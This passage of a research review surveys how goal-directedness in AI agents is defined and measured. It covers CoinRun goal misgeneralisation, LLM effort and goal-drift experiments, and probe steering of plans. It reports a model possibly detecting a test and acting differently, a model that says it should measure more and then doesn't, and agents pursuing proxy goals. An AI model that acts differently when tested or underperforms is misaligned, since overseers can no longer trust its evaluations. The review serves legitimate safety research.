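| Flint | Whether the system reaches a small target set from many states, despite disturbances | Passes together with its room | Fails if it lists moves, but passes if it resets the state |
| Orseau and colleagues | Whether a goal or a rule better predicts the recorded behaviour | Borderline | Can pass as an agent if the record shows only an efficient route |
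| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the policy would change if actions had different effects | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Fails alone, passes with its designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts decisions in the circumstances met | Scores high if the room is sometimes cold and sometimes warm | Scores anywhere from zero to the maximum, depending on the circumstances |

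Only Flint's definition requires recovery during a run. Kenton and colleagues require adaptation between environments. The other two proposals require neither, though both give better evidence when the record includes disturbances. None of the four states the independence condition that Nagel took from Sommerhoff, but the second corridor example comes close to it. The cheese's position and the mouse's move could each have varied without the other, and they match only for the mouse that goes to the cheese.

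The difference between recovery and adaptation matters for a system trained by reinforcement learning because developers usually freeze its policy after training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy, in general, is not. If someone changed the effects of its actions, the frozen policy would keep following the old rule until someone retrained it.

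Suppose a car has been trained to move by −x when it is x units right of the middle of its lane. If a pothole knocks it 1 unit to the right, it moves 1 unit left, back to the middle. If a mechanic then reverses the steering, the same rule moves the car from 1 unit off the middle to 2, then 4, then 8. Retraining with the reversed steering would produce the rule "move by +x", and the car would keep to its lane again. While its policy is frozen, the car can correct its position but not its rule, which changes only when training produces a new version of the car.

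A system can also adapt to changes without correcting errors as they arise. Suppose a program used each month's heating bills to set the boiler's timetable for the next. It would adapt if fuel prices or the boiler changed, and so would satisfy the definition in *Discovering Agents*, but on any given morning the boiler would follow the timetable whatever the temperature.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the creation process should count because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. This helps explain why the car's rule suits its steering. But training can finish long before the car meets a pothole, and the rule the car has now brings it back into its lane. We need to test correction in use to learn whether a frozen system will keep heading for a destination when people put obstacles in its way, and to test the training process to learn whether further training would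 produce a way round a new restriction.

A frozen policy can still adapt if it takes account of the whole history. For example, a heating controller might have the fixed rule "turn the switch on for a minute; if the room gets warmer, treat on as heating, and otherwise treat it as cooling". If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the controller will start using its switch the other way round, although nobody has altered its program. Whether its policy has changed depends on what we call the policy, because the complete rule is the same but the part that links temperature to the switch is different. This is the labelling problem that MacDermott and colleagues found, and it affects any frozen AI system with a memory. It is sensible to specify how long the system has to learn about a change, and then see whether its behaviour adapts within that time.

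A related weakness of MEG is that it averages over the situations a system actually meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating the score in deliberately altered environments, as *Discovering Agents* would, to separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit. In the corridor example, moving the cheese is enough to separate them.

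### Ability, and the observer's choices

A system can fail to reach a goal because it is not pursuing it or because it is not capable enough. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow. In words, the measure is

(actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tower from blocks. Random stacking would produce 10 centimetres, the model's measured skills would allow 50, and it builds 40. Its score is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will build a lower tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best it can. A score above 1 means the investigator has underestimated the model's abilities.

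The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. But persistence compares a system with one that never takes a wrong step, while this measure compares a system with the best it can do, so it suits models of very different ability. It doesn't require disturbing the model, though, so a model can score highly without correcting anything along the way.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticises the definition by MacDermott and colleagues on conceptual and technical grounds, and says that accounts based on a system's inner mechanism also have trouble drawing boundaries. On this view, a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

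The corridor example partly supports this. The score for "go right" ranges from 0 to log 2 depending on where the cheese tends to be, and an investigator who chose different outcomes would get different numbers. But once the investigator has specified the corridor, the options and the outcomes, anyone who calculates the score will get the same result. We can measure speed even though it also depends on a choice of reference frame. Some facts depend even less on a model. If somebody moves the cheese to the left, one mouse turns left and the other doesn't, whichever definition the observer prefers. The observer still has to choose which changes to try and which outcomes to record.

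*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for judging agents, lists resilience and adaptation among the components of goal-directed behaviour. It describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how stable a system's goal is when instructions are ambiguous and when somebody tries to redirect the system. A system at the lowest level has no representation of a goal and merely reacts, while one at the next level can restate its goal but is easy to divert.

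A thermostat would presumably go at the bottom of this scale, even though it holds its target temperature when the weather changes. A script presents the opposite difficulty. A heating timer set for six will switch on at six whatever anyone says to it, but only because it cannot detect speech. Resistance to redirection is evidence of a stable goal only if the system can register the attempt and could have followed it. An evaluator can check this by giving the system a legitimate new goal. If the system adopts that goal and then resists being diverted from it, it is not just running through a fixed sequence.

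## What experiments on trained AI agents show

If the cheese is always at the right-hand end of a corridor, nobody can tell a mouse that goes right from one that goes to the cheese, and the maximum entropy measure gives both the same score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a similar situation in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward.

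Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. In unfamiliar conditions, the agent keeps its skills but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

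The agent still picks up many coins by accident. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 per cent. Correcting for that baseline, as Lee and McShea's persistence formula corrects for random movement, gives (0.5913 − 0.5550)/(1 − 0.5550), or about 0.08. This small excess may itself come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

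A little variation in where the coin appears during training greatly changes the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later reach coins placed anywhere. The original 100,000 levels were very diverse, but none separated the coin from the end of the level.

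### A routine or another goal

The CoinRun agent got past enemies and obstacles in new levels, so it was not following a fixed sequence of moves. But an agent following a rule such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way" would also get past them, without aiming at any particular place.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the wall was not its destination. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the system as a whole may not have had a single goal.

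A more informative perturbation would be a barrier that the agent could pass only by first going left. An agent that only tended to move right would push against the barrier, like William James's iron filings against the card, while one directed at the right-hand end would go around it. Mirror-image levels would also help, because the agent would have to move left to reach the end.

The maze experiments in the same paper come closer to this test. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. It could not have got there by always heading in one direction, because routes through a maze often lead away from their destination at first, and the mazes varied too much for a memorised route to work. This is fairly good evidence that the agent was competently pursuing a place, though its designers intended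 it to pursue the cheese.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so it learned to value keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

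Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the paths leading efficiently to a goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than for any claim about the trained networks.

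### Ability and effort

The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* requires an estimate of how well a model could do a task given its abilities, so the researchers tested each model on the parts of the task as well as on the whole.

The simplest task is to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. Suppose two of the blocks are 9 and 8.5 centimetres high. With one reading of each, the shorter block will look taller about 34 per cent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 11 per cent, so building the best tower depends more on repeated measurement than on skill.

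The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this kind to the heights of the blocks in the tower task and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave the tower the model should have built if it had measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers step by step, and to do so without knowing the heights beforehand. During building, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a fifth of its messages.

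Of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They still seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, but the shortfall was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

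The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models attempted the whole task. Long conversations can make models less accurate, but conversation length therefore does not fully explain the weaker performance on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the difference.

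The two leading models scored very high, though not perfectly, on building towers despite the random actions. They did about as well in the larger task as in the building test alone. In a separate test that came closer to measuring persistence, the researchers asked for a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether the model rebuilt it or gave up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked similarly on this test and on use of abilities.

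These tests date from March and April 2025 and excluded models trained to reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's replies. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to newer systems.

### Goals that drift

In a long task, a model also has to keep to its goal when it is under pressure to pursue another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the opening instructions) set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news articles and emails that argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but did not order them to change.

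The main drift score compares each run under pressure with a run without it. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the goal the model's "one and only goal".

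In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later. The longer this first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. They failed to sell unsuitable shares more often than they bought new unsuitable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases in 240 runs.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long, meaningless message, which produced little drift. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the model's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They suggest that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a model can resist pressure by repeating its first few moves. Its steadiness would then be weak evidence of what it would do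 once the goal required different moves.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all kept to the goal of profit with hardly any drift through 30 steps of pressure, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. This is a better test of correction, because the model is already off course when it begins. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

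In a more difficult test, the inherited record contained 32 steps devoted to a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Drift here is roughly the fraction of the fund invested in unsuitable companies. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable shares. Suppose a fund has all of its $100 million in such companies and receives another $10 million at every step. If the agent invests all the new money correctly and sells nothing, drift falls to 100/110, or 0.91, after one step and to 0.5 after ten. An agent that had never noticed the original error would produce the same improvement, so a falling score is not enough to show error-correction.

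Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through, rewriting a model's system prompt to require lower emissions after it had pursued profit for 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to.

These results may not carry over to other tasks. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients first, nearly all of them recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The samples were also small, with ten runs per condition for the fund and five for the emergency room.

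### Looking at plans from the inside

Researchers can also interfere with the internal states that seem to guide an agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Simple trained classifiers, called probes, read the network's internal activity for each square. One set predicted whether the player would next step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would next push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes across the board. The routes improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving, and in some examples they changed when walls appeared or disappeared.

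To test whether these plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. The network normally took the short one. For each square they wanted to change, they added a pattern w, taken from the probe, to the network's activity g:

g′ = g + w

w was the pattern for "never" on the short route and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. The change counted as successful only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

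| What the researchers redirected | Success with patterns from trained probes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 90.1 to 98.8 per cent | 27.8 to 33.7 per cent |
| The route of a box | 56.2 to 80.6 per cent | 4.1 to 31.5 per cent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The changes altered the route but not the goal, since the boxes still reached their targets. This is strong evidence that the internal plans help cause the behaviour. It doesn't show that the network corrects faulty plans, because the researchers suppressed the short route at every step. Testing for correction would mean altering the plan once and seeing whether the network corrects it, much as one could test a torpedo by knocking it off course.

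In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, the task of reaching a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

The model also completed tasks that required fetching a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

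Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the player and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. If the model was acting on a mistaken map, many of its errors were not failures to pursue the goal. But a wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent for the recovered map.

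The researchers also failed to change the model's moves by altering its activity in a single layer at the text positions they had probed. They succeeded only by changing all the layers at once, at certain other positions. There is much less reason here than in the Sokoban study to think that the map the probes found guides the model.

### Recovering from errors at work

Agents that use computers make many errors even when nobody disturbs them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that they recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8 per cent) in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 errors (32.8 per cent) on the web. When the record of a desktop task showed that the agent had recognised an error, it recovered within two more steps 73.3 per cent of the time. These cases are better evidence of error-correction than the totals, which may include errors that later steps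 undid by chance.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how such recoveries happen. Computing faults sometimes made an agent send a badly formed instruction to another program. The agent recovered in 3.3 to 25.9 per cent of these cases, either because it found that the intended change had not occurred or because it compared its instruction with the required format. Both kinds of recovery are closed-loop. Agents never recovered when a fault made them repeat a single fragment of text until they reached the output limit, but they had no chance to, because the test software ended the run at that point.

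Plausible but false information may be harder to notice than a badly formed instruction, which often leaves a visible sign that something went wrong. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), researchers altered the information that reached agents during a task, and the agents often passed the altered information on without any sign of having noticed.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise tests of recovery that check only whether repeated runs pick the same action as best. Suppose two actions succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time in one situation, and 20 and 10 per cent in another. If an agent tries each action once, the results are as follows.

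| Result | Success rates of 90 and 80 per cent | Success rates of 20 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action works | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Only the second action works | 8 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Both work | 72 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Neither works | 2 per cent | 72 per cent |

A test that records only the winner counts the last two rows as ties. Both situations then produce ties 74 per cent of the time, so the test can't distinguish them, even though recovery is likely in one and rare in the other.

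### Why the results are hard to interpret

Some perturbations are too similar to what an agent has already encountered. Arghal and colleagues generated their grids at random, so a rotated grid was just another grid of the same kind. Rotating the grids made no difference to the model's behaviour, which rules out a bias towards one side but doesn't show how the model would handle something unfamiliar. Similarly, a model's training data may include many failed commands followed by corrected ones. Its retries would still be error-correction, but they would be weak evidence that it could handle a new kind of failure.

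An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Menon and colleagues found signs of this in some transcripts from an experiment that gave models one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's first message. Several models followed the user, possibly because they detected a test and were showing how adaptable they could be. An experimenter could check this by keeping the conflict the same while making the setting look more or less like a test.

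Sometimes the correction comes from outside the model. GPT-5-mini returned reliably to its goal only when the prompt said that the whole budget included shares it already held. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark in which agents' tools return errors or corrupted results, a hint raised the average success rates of four models by 1.2 to 6.1 percentage points. The surrounding software can also help, for instance by automatically repeating a failed command. The model, prompt and software together may correct errors that the model alone would not. To find out which part is responsible for the correction, researchers have to remove the hints and automatic retries one at a time.

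The goal is also difficult to identify. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* acknowledges that developers may have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that measures each block only once might be pursuing brevity effectively. Making extra measurements quicker to request would help distinguish this from a lack of effort.

The results for the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash are similarly hard to interpret. It took on GPT-4o-mini's drift from profit towards lower emissions. It switched readily when a new prompt demanded lower emissions, and when the prompt demanded profit but the user asked for lower emissions, it followed the user. A standing preference for lower emissions could explain all three results, although the model resisted ordinary pressure towards lower emissions. Repeating the experiments with the two goals swapped would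 test this explanation.

Asking a model about its goal may not settle the matter. Arike and colleagues asked their models at the end of each run what goal they were pursuing, and models that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong one. But the record of past trades could have shaped both the answer and the trading. Human observers may do no better if they watch only the most visible behaviour, as when viewers in the control blindness experiments described the pen and missed the knot.
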